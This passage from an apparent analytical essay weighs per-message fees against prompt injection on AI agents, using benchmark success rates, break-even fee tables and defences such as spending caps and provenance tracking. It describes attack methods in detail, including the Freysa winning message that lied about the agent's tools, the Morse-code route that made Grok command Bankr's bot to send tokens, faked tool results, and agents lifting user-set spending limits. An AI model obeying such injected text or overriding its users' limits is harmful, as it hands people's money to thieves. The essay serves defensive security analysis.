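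In both studies, the money depended on whether the claim was true. The researchers had classified the headlines in advance, and buyers learned a product's quality after receiving it. A deposit doesn't depend on the truth in this way if a fooled agent returns it, so scammers could exploit agents that learned to trust staked claims in general. Neither result applies to takeover, since a hidden instruction doesn't have to make a checkable claim.

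### An experiment that would fill the gap

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offer a good model for testing whether payment affects trust. They showed AI shoppers two closely matched products and added one sentence to one of them, such as "Recommended by audio experts." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. They also switched the order of the products, because models tend to favour whatever comes first, and compared the sentences with neutral ones, because models may react to any added text.

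A similar test for paid messages could use the bakery's assistant. Each message would be a genuine change of bank details, a false one, or an invoice with a hidden instruction. The assistant would read every message, and only a line above it would vary at random:

| Line above the message | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant's normal behaviour |
| A neutral line of similar length | The effect of any extra text |
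| The sender paid a $1 fee | A fee |
| The sender left a $1 refundable deposit | A deposit |
| The sender left a $100 refundable deposit | The amount |
| Verified sender | An endorsement that doesn't mention money |

The researchers would record how often the assistant changed the bank details without checking, and how often it followed the hidden instruction. If payment made it accept more changes, both genuine and false, it would simply have become more gullible. The researchers could also add warning signs to the false messages, such as a misspelled company name, until the assistant refused half of them. They could then count how many more signs were needed to reach that point when the sender had paid a deposit. This would measure the deposit's influence even on an assistant that accepts nearly everything at first.

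Small effects would be hard to rule out. If an attack normally works 1% of the time, detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 7,700 messages per condition by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a rise to 1.1%, which is enough to offset a $1 fee when the payoff is $1,000, takes about 163,000, more than the 113,472 trials in Buecheler and colleagues' entire study. It would be safer for the server to check the payment without telling the model about it, although an attacker could still write "I have paid" in the message.

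Testing whether a fee deters attackers would require a second experiment in which people spend their own money. Researchers could set up many inboxes whose agents guard either $10 or $1,000, randomly set the fee at zero, ten cents, $1 or $10 per message, and let attackers keep whatever they steal. Other participants would need to contact the same agents for honest reasons, so that the researchers could count both the thefts each fee prevented and the useful messages it kept out.

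## How often injection succeeds, and the fee that implies

Until someone runs an experiment with real attackers, the best way to estimate a fee that would deter prompt injection is to multiply a measured success rate by an assumed payoff. Several recent tests provide success rates, though most of them measure takeover of the agent rather than deception.

### The Gray Swan competition

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made almost 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

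In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Other scenarios involve agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Of the other nine scenarios, seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

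The success rates would have been much higher if they had included harmful actions that the agent didn't hide from the user. A thief who needs a single irreversible payment may not care whether the user finds out a minute later. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the action, it hid it only 24% of the time, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. At that rate, the break-even fee for a $10,000 payoff rises from $50 to about $210.

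In other ways, the contest was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and saw how the agent responded. The organisers also asked the companies to turn off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks. They didn't test attacks spread over several messages.

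### Newer models

AI companies have released newer models since the contest. Gray Swan has turned the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic published results on this benchmark in its September 2026 system card (a report on safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
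| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | | | 9.2% |
| Most other leading models | | | 24% to 53% |

The results for Opus 5 show how much these rates depend on the attacks used. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, the rate had risen to 4.8%. Between those months, nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the published results, and the testers started running Claude models with Anthropic's usual blocking software.

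Later models may do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, says the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that cheaper models are improving too.

OpenAI's models also fail more often when an attack comes in outside material than when it is in the chat itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks in the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and external content. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the newer model's robustness as 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second score is the relevant one for an inbox, because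 a stranger's email is outside material. If it means that 2.87% of attacks succeed, the break-even fee for a $10,000 payoff is $287, compared with $1 for direct attacks. These percentages can't be compared with Gray Swan's unless the attacks were equally strong.

### From success rates to fees

The table below shows the break-even fees at these rates, assuming the attacker has no other costs. For 15 attempts, the fee is the expected takings divided by 15, as if the attacker paid for all the messages in advance.

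| Model and number of attempts | Payoff of $100 | Payoff of $10,000 | Payoff of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, one | $0.07 | $7 | $140 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 15 | $0.07 | $7 | $133 |
| Claude Opus 5, one | $0.40 | $40 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 5, 15 | $0.32 | $32 | $640 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 15 | $0.61 | $61 | $1,227 |
| A model at 24% within 15 | $1.60 | $160 | $3,200 |
| A model at 53% within 15 | $3.53 | $353 | $7,067 |

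The first row uses a rate of 0.07%, which is more exact than the published 0.1% and comes from the five successes in 7,124 trials in Anthropic's breakdown. With so few successes, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%, which gives a fee of $2 to $16 for a $10,000 payoff. For the weaker models, the table understates the fee somewhat, because an attacker who stops after a success doesn't pay for the remaining messages.

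At Milne's price of $1 per message, an attack on Fable 5.1 would be profitable only if a success were worth more than about $1,400. The threshold is $250 for Opus 5 and $28 for a model that attackers compromise 53% of the time within 15 attempts. Choosing a robust model therefore deters attacks more than a small fee increase does. With a $10,000 payoff, switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 reduces the attacker's expected takings by $33 per message. That lowers the attacker's profit as much as a $33 fee increase would, without charging honest senders more.

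The running example of rare invoice theft assumes that one message in 1,000 succeeds. That is close to Fable 5.1's rate on the benchmark, but attacks succeed more often against most of its competitors.

Payoffs are harder to measure than success rates. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs the victim $5.89 million, but some of that loss brings the attacker nothing. If the attacker gained only 1% of it, or $58,900, the break-even fee would still be about $41 for Fable 5.1 and $236 for Opus 5.

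### Browsers, code and email

An average across different kinds of work can greatly understate the risk in one of them. In the competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools such as email and shopping services, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use, almost double the rate in tool use.

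On the newer benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The tool-use result is the most encouraging for charging, because an assistant that reads invoices through an email tool is closest to that category. A rate that rounds to 0.0% is below 0.05%, so the break-even fee is less than 33 cents per message for a $10,000 payoff and less than $7 for a $200,000 one. A flour supplier might well pay that. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks that Gray Swan collected in advance, and a determined thief would look for new ones.

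Anthropic also reports tests with stronger attackers. For coding and computer use, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model. All the figures are for models that reason before answering.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards | Break-even fee with safeguards, $10,000 payoff |
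|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 9.26% | 2.05% | $205 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 56.87% | 12.80% | $1,280 |
| Computer use | 0.18% | 0.07% | 0.07% | $7 |
| Browser | 2.09% | 2.64% | 0% | Too few successes to estimate |

The coding results mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that Anthropic's software flags as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, it received about 64% of requests. Attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those, and on none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined rate is still the right one for setting a fee, because attackers face the whole system, including the older model.

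The safeguards reduced attackers' expected takings by more than any plausible fee could. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, software that inspects incoming material cut the success rate from 57% to 13%. For a $10,000 payoff, that removes about $4,400 of expected takings per message. The browser safeguards also include a check on risky actions, and they stopped all 1,100 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.27%, which would put the break-even fee at $27.

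### Why attempts aren't independent

Multiplying a single-attempt rate by the number of attempts can be badly misleading. The table compares results from an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported by The Decoder, with those expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
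| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so the attacker succeeds early on the easy ones and spends the remaining attempts on the hard ones. Anthropic's coding test with the earlier attacker shows the same pattern. Overall, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but nine of the 40 scenarios survived 200 attempts each. If every attempt had had a 9.26% chance of success, the probability of even one scenario surviving would have been less than one in a million.

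VentureBeat gives a more extreme example from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th.

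This makes a fee useful in a way the average rate doesn't show. Suppose a successful attack on Opus 4.5 is worth $100. The first attempt is worth $4.70 to the attacker. After one failure, the next nine are worth an average of about $3.90 each. After ten failures, the average for the remaining attempts drops to about 65 cents, because the target is probably one of the hard ones. A $1 fee wouldn't prevent the first few attempts, but the attacker should give up well before the hundredth. If they stopped after the tenth, their chance of success would be 34%, compared with 63% over a hundred attempts.

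An attack that has worked once often works again, so an attacker can find one that works and send it to many similar agents. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, the attacks worked again at least half the time on Claude and GPT models.

Suppose 1,000 people run nearly identical agents on Fable 5.1, each successful injection earns the attacker $10, and every message costs $1. If each message had an independent 0.07% chance of succeeding, it would bring in less than a cent on average, and the attacker would lose almost the whole fee. But the attacker could spend about $1,400 finding a message that works, then send it to all 1,000 agents for $1,000. If it succeeds half the time, it brings in $5,000, leaving a profit of about $2,600 after both expenses. This example favours the attacker, because real agents have different instructions and tools, and owners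 may spot the attack before it reaches everyone.

### Benchmark attacks aren't average messages

Most people who try prompt injection are probably less skilled than the attackers whose work ends up in a benchmark. Gray Swan started with attacks that had already succeeded and kept those that worked on many models. Success rates for such attacks will overestimate how often a beginner succeeds with an old trick copied from the internet.

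These success rates may underestimate a skilled attacker, since developers can train their models against known attacks. Gray Swan gives each company the attacks on its own models so that it can do this. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to look for new attacks. A near-zero rate on an old test is therefore weak evidence of safety. On the same 40 coding scenarios, one version of Gray Swan's automated attacker had a 2.68% success rate against Opus 5, while a version with longer and more varied training had a 90.93% success rate.

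Skill also varied widely among the competitors. One participant submitted every attack based on a template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An average over 464 people is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do, and if the fee were high, mainly the best would still find attacks profitable.

Attacks that beat strong models often work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses could therefore develop attacks against a robust one.

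### What preparation costs

The success rates so far include every failed attempt, as if the attacker paid to send each one. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent pays the fee only for the final message, which may have a 50% chance of working instead of 0.5%. At those rates, the break-even fee for a $10,000 payoff rises from $50 to $5,000, minus the cost of practising.

The *SecPO* averages given earlier put the cost of practice at $5.92 and $34.90 per successful attack, and the Gray Swan prizes give another rough figure. The $40,000 in prizes comes to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per success. At 15 cents per attempt, a success cost $1.73 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and $29 against Opus 4.5. These figures leave out computing, and many participants presumably earned less than their time was worth. Participants also practised on the exact scenario in which their attack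 had to work, which a real attacker can't normally do.

If an attempt against Fable 5.1 also cost 15 cents, a working attack would cost about $210, because only 0.07% of attempts succeed. The table shows the highest fee an attacker could then pay on each final message and still break even, assuming the message works half the time.

| Number of similar agents attacked | Payoff of $100 each | Payoff of $10,000 each |
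|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unprofitable even without a fee | $4,790 |
| 10 | $29 | $4,979 |
| 1,000 | About $50 | About $5,000 |

The cost of preparing an attack may by itself be enough to protect an agent that guards $100 and differs from every other agent, but it offers little protection to an agent that guards $10,000 or is one of thousands of copies. The 50% success rate is probably too high for an attacker who can't see the real agent's instructions. At 5%, the fee for a single $10,000 target would fall to about $290, which is still more than most strangers would pay to send an email.

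### False news for trading agents

A model that ignores hidden instructions can still be misled by false information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* compares these two attacks on agents that trade shares. Prompt injection changed the agent's decision 14% of the time, and fabricated news changed it 62%. Two fake news items of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks in the study, in every run.

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. GPT-4o, a larger model, ignored several of the weaker kinds of false information, but plain fabricated facts still changed its decision 93% of the time. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better. The agents could not check whether the news was true and were instructed to act on it, so a more capable model had little other basis for its decision.

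The agent reacted strongly to signs of credibility. When the researchers removed a named source or a "BREAKING" tag from an item that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero, although the claim was the same. A label showing that the sender had paid might influence the agent similarly, which is another reason not to show it to the model.

Posting a false item costs less than a cent. If the attacker earns the $10 per agent mentioned earlier only from agents that change their decision, the fee per post would have to reach the following levels:

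| Agents reading the feed | Fee to deter false news (62% success) | Fee to deter prompt injection (14% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.20 | $1.40 |
| 100 | $620 | $140 |
| 10,000 | $62,000 | $14,000 |

These fees are probably too high, because the study counted any change in what or how much the agent traded as a success. An attacker who wants to profit has to predict the direction of the change. Even if only one agent in ten traded as the attacker hoped, a feed with 10,000 readers would need a fee of $10,000 per post, and no ordinary user would pay that to share news.

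Changing how the agents make decisions worked better in some cases. False items still succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated the news as equals, but only 9% of the time when the agents reported to one that made the final decision. With 10,000 readers, that would lower the break-even fee from $62,000 to $9,000, so the feed would still be worth attacking.

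## Attacks on agents that hold money

In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it money, ordered it never to give the money away, and invited the public to pay a fee per message to try to persuade it to hand the money over. This is the best-documented case of an agent that charged its attackers.

### The Freysa contest

The first message cost $10, and each message raised the price for all players by 0.78%, up to a maximum of $4,500. Players paid in ether, the currency of Ethereum, and 70% of each fee went into the prize, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* gives the starting prize as $3,000 and states that the agent's instructions were public.

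Over about a week, 195 people sent 482 messages. Some posed as security auditors, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. A player called p0pular.eth won $47,316.05 with the last message.

Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reproduces what is probably the winning text. The player pretended to open a new terminal session and told Freysa not to refuse, apologise or explain. The player then claimed that the tool that released the prize was for accepting money and that Freysa's other tool was for blocking withdrawals, and offered to contribute $100. Freysa used the first tool to accept the gift, which sent the player everything it had. The message combined takeover with deception, since the player gave the agent orders and also lied about what its tools did.

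### What the players paid

Adding up the price schedule over 482 messages gives

10 × (1.0078^482 − 1) / 0.0078

or about $53,000 in fees. The average message cost about $110 and the last one $420. The Decoder reported an average of $418.93, but 482 messages at that price would have cost more than $200,000. Its figure is probably the final fee.

The reported amounts are somewhat higher than the schedule implies. The Block gives a final fee of $449, 7% more than the schedule's $420. If the developers fixed the schedule in ether at the start, a 7% rise in ether's price during the game would explain the difference. It would also raise the total fees to about $56,700 at the closing price. But 70% of that plus the starting money is only $42,900, which leaves about $4,400 of the prize unexplained. Perhaps the developers added money or put in more than 70% of some fees. If fees at the 70% rate supplied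 all of the prize except the starting money, they totaled about $63,000.

The table follows the original dollar schedule. The last column is the fee divided by the prize, which is the chance of success a player needed for a message to be worth sending.

| Message | Fee | Prize at that point | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% |
| 100th | $22 | $4,000 | 0.53% |
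| 200th | $47 | $6,300 | 0.74% |
| 300th | $102 | $11,300 | 0.91% |
| 400th | $222 | $22,000 | 1.01% |
| 482nd | $420 | $39,800 | 1.06% |

At the reported fee and prize, the winner needed just under a 1% chance of success to break even on average. The fee rose 42-fold, but the break-even chance only tripled because the fees also added to the prize. Under these rules, that chance could never have risen above about 1.1%. To raise it to 10%, the developers would have had to increase the fee by about 7% with each message, and the hundredth message would have cost $8,100.

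One success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2%. With that chance of success, a player would win $98 on average from the last message, so a $449 fee was more than four times the break-even fee for a typical player. The fee didn't protect the agent from a player whose message was much better than typical.

The players as a group probably lost money, paying roughly $6,000 to $16,000 more than the winner took. On the original schedule, total fees would pass $10,000 and exceed the prize at about the 280th message, so a group loss was certain if nobody had won by then. But each player paid only for their own messages, so the other 194 players' losses gave the winner no reason to stop.

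Tokens may have offset the players' losses. According to Freysa's answers, relayed by its developers in The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*, 15% of the fees went back to the players. CoinDesk describes this as buying FAI, the game's own cryptocurrency, on their behalf. At the purchase price, the tokens would have covered most of the group's loss under the $56,700 estimate. According to Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained*, FAI rose about 6,000-fold from its low on November 23 to its peak in early January. Players who received tokens during the game and sold near the peak may have made a large profit from failed attacks. It isn't clear whether every message in this first round earned tokens.

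### What a game with a prize can show

Freysa shows that a high and rising fee doesn't make a vulnerable agent safe, but it's much less useful for predicting how many thieves a fee would deter. Contestants knew the size of the prize, could take it legally, and may have paid for fun or fame, whereas a thief often has to guess what an agent controls and risks prosecution. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) records the payout as harm to property, even though the developers had offered the money as a prize.

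The public instructions also made it easier for attackers to practise privately, although the developers hadn't named the model. The game had no honest senders, but an ordinary business does, and it couldn't let 481 hostile messages raise the price of a genuine enquiry to $449.

The price seems to have discouraged some players. In the second round, the developers lowered the maximum fee to $20 because many people had been "scared to message Freysa". Someone won that round too, taking $12,920. At the maximum fee, a message was worth sending if it had at least a one in 646 chance of winning, compared with about one in 105 at the end of the first round. According to Plisio, the winner filled the conversation with role-play messages until the agent treated them as new instructions.

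In the third round, the maximum fee was $200 and the goal changed to making Freysa say "I love you" within five messages. The winner took $20,843. Players therefore beat the agent at maximum fees of $20, $200 and $4,500. Each round had only one winner and different rules, so the rounds can't show how the fee affected the success rate.

### A theft by Morse code

In May 2026, someone used prompt injection to steal tokens worth between $155,000 and $200,000 from a wallet tied to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The wallet belonged to a service called Bankr, which sends and trades tokens for people who write commands to its bot on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* together describe the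 route:

1. Grok's wallet held a membership token that unlocked more of Bankr's transfer functions. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker had given it to Grok, while CryptoSlate describes the attacker as finding it there.
2. The attacker posted a payment instruction to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it and published the result in plain English, with Bankr's bot tagged.
4. The bot took Grok's reply for a command and sent three billion tokens to the attacker.

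The attacker wouldn't have paid a charge on messages to Bankr, because the command came from Grok. Bankr would have either billed Grok's wallet or let the message through free because it came from a known account. If Grok had charged $1 to read posts from strangers, the attacker would have paid $1 per attempt.

The attacker returned about 80% of the money. A group representing the token's holders told reporters that this happened only after they had identified the attacker. Even the remaining fifth was worth $31,000 to $40,000, enough to pay for more than 300 failed attempts at $100 each.

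An earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored everything Grok wrote, to prevent this kind of attack. The developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software.

### How common such thefts are

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of 253 incidents involving AI agents between January 2025 and October 2026. Checking them against primary sources and excluding unsuitable ones left 199, of which 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Only two of those 72 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In one of the 62, an agent gave away tokens worth $441,000, more than twice what the Grok attacker took, after a mix-up over units.

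By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injections. The table compares some of them with the Grok theft.

| Attack | Loss | How the text reached the agent | Would a paid inbox have charged for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankr | $155,000 to $200,000, mostly returned | A public post, then another agent's reply | No |
| EchoLeak, on Microsoft's Copilot | Demonstration | An email | Yes, if it came from a stranger |
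| ForcedLeak, on Salesforce's agents | Demonstration | A web form for sales enquiries | Only if the form charged too |
| CamoLeak, on GitHub's Copilot | Demonstration | A hidden comment on proposed code | No |
| An attack on the Comet browser | Demonstration | A web page | No |

Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve such demonstrations offline and ran five current models on them. The attacks caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. They could reproduce the Grok theft only with Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model. Known attacks therefore seem to stop working fairly quickly, though a thief can still use a new one to steal money before it stops working.

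The small number of real thefts is reassuring but weak evidence. The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, and a company that loses money to a hidden instruction may do neither. Until recently, few agents held much money. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for attacking agents with hidden instructions.

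### Getting around the charge

Documents are an obvious route for prompt injection. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two Claude models as operators of a cryptocurrency wallet, with injections in six tasks. Both models ignored a false invoice, the attack most likely to come through an inbox, but fell for a fake bridge (a service for moving money between blockchains) whose address an attacker had put in the documentation. A software check then refused the payment. The results are only illustrative because each model tried each task once and both knew they were working on a test network.

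Tools that the user installs may be more dangerous than messages. In Wang and colleagues' tests, malicious or altered tools led the five models to cause harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, compared with 0% to 28% for prompt injection and similar untrusted instructions. One tool secretly added a recipient to outgoing email, and GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all three sessions. A fee on messages from strangers would not have applied, because the user had chosen the tool.

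Other software on the same computer can also reach the agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. The assistant waited for the user to click before starting certain tasks, but didn't check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could fake the click with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, including messages from people who had never paid to reach the agent.

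Trusted senders are a bigger problem for agents than for people. An attacker normally has to steal a password to write from a friend's email account, but may need only an injected message to write through an agent, as happened with Grok. Suppose an attacker pays $1 to take over a poorly protected agent whose messages 200 other agents accept for free. The attacker can then reach those agents for half a cent each. Better-protected agents may still resist the message, but the charge adds little to their protection.

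Attackers can also pay with stolen money, as Levine warned about email postage. The money from the Grok theft alone would have paid for at least 155,000 messages at $1 each.

### The wallet as a target

If agents have to pay to write to strangers, each needs access to some money, such as a wallet for message fees, and an attacker who takes over the agent can empty that wallet. An assistant that only reads and summarises email has no money for an attacker to take. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues more generally that such access creates new ways for agents to cause harm.

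This can undo the effect of the fee. Suppose every inbox charges f and an agent keeps enough money to send m messages. Its wallet then holds m times f. An attack that empties the wallet with probability p brings in pmf on average and costs f to send. The wallet alone pays for the attack when

pm > 1

Raising the fee everywhere doesn't help, because the attacker's postage costs and the value of the agent's postage money rise in proportion. At a success rate of 0.4%, roughly what attackers achieved against Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark discussed earlier, an agent becomes worth attacking for its postage money once it carries enough for 250 messages. If the attacker has practised privately and the message works half the time, the break-even point falls to two messages' worth. At $1 a message, such a small theft would hardly be worth the effort of preparing the attack for one agent, but it might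 be for thousands of similar agents.

A small balance with frequent top-ups keeps m low, provided the agent can't order the top-ups itself. The wallet also shouldn't be connected to the account that pays invoices.

Agents that expect to pay small charges may also be easier to trick into paying false ones. One injection in *Proof-Gated Signing* told the agent to pay a "fee" when it exchanged tokens. Neither of the two models tested paid it, but the weaker one abandoned the whole task. An agent that uses paid inboxes has to accept some unfamiliar charges, but accepting all of them would let anyone take its money by asking for it.

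Incoming fees create a similar risk. If an agent keeps them in a wallet it can spend from, the amount an attacker could steal grows with every message, as Freysa's prize pool did. An inbox that receives 1,000 messages a month at $1 each would hold $12,000 after a year. Sending the fees directly to an account the agent can't spend from avoids this risk.

### Giving the attacker less to win

Limiting how much an attacker can steal can make an attack unprofitable without charging honest senders. The invoice thief in the earlier example, who succeeds once in 1,000 messages and spends $5 on each, profits at any fee below $195. Now suppose fixed software prevents the assistant from sending more than $500 to any account it hasn't paid before, until a person has checked the account. Each message then brings in 50 cents on average, so the thief loses $4.50 per message even with no fee. Even if every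 message worked, the thief would get at most $500 from each.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test of such rules for payments. Uchibeke works for the company that makes the software tested. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to make an agent at a simulated bank send money to recipients its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models. In one condition, every payment the model requested went through. In the other, a program first checked the recipient and amount against fixed rules.

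In the three settings where the rules allowed some payments and forbade others, the models alone made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 trials. With the program in place, they made none in 69,297 trials, while 25,370 permitted payments still went through. Many trials came from the same few contestants, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from that many independent trials. Allowing for this, Uchibeke puts the upper limit on forbidden payments with the program at 0.38% of contest sessions.

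Contestants obtained 111 of the 140 forbidden payments with one trick. They wrote a fake result from the bank's own verification tool, which made it look as if the agent had already checked the recipient. The trick worked on seven of the models. It didn't affect the program, because the program checked the recipient of the actual payment and not the conversation.

Uchibeke didn't test ordinary customers' requests, so the study doesn't show how often such rules would block a legitimate payment. Uchibeke also didn't assess whether the permitted payments were justified. An approved supplier who sends a false invoice would get past a list of approved recipients, though the amount limit would still apply.

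Limits protect the user only if the agent can't change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models that could read one-time passwords sent to the user's email, and nine of them lifted the spending limits the user had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). An assistant that manages a mailbox can often read such passwords, so the confirmation should go to a device or account it can't access.

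Someone also has to set the limits. Bankr's documentation describes lists of approved recipients, which could have stopped the Grok theft. But Bankr had created the wallet automatically, and nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered it. A low default limit would have protected the wallet without anyone having to configure it.

Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of protection against attacks and accidents, not just those involving money. For some protections, they also wrote new versions of the attack or hazard designed to get past them. The table combines their results for five models.

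| Protection | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Fixed checks, such as approved lists, spending caps and restricted credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

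Fixed checks did much worse after attackers adapted because some looked only at the form of an action. For instance, a rule that blocked certain web addresses didn't stop an agent from fetching the same data from an unlisted address. When a tool changed after the user had approved it, a check of its name failed to prevent harm in 15 of 16 sessions, while a check that compared its full description with the approved version prevented harm in all 16.

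Tracking where data comes from seems especially suitable for invoices. The software records that an account number came from a stranger's email and blocks its use in a payment, so it doesn't have to detect the lie or the hidden instruction. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.6-luna, this protection also let most tasks finish.

Requiring a person to approve payments reduced task completion more. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with approval, compared with 40% without any protection. The perfect safety record also overstates the protection, because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for. Real people get tired of confirming payments and start approving them without looking. Requiring approval only for unusual payments, such as large ones or those to new accounts, would reduce both problems.

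Approval works better against takeover than against deception. If a hidden instruction makes the bakery's assistant pay a stranger, the baker will probably see that the payment makes no sense. But if a letter in the supplier's name announces a new bank account, the baker may believe it just as the assistant did. Before approving the change, the baker should call the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the letter.
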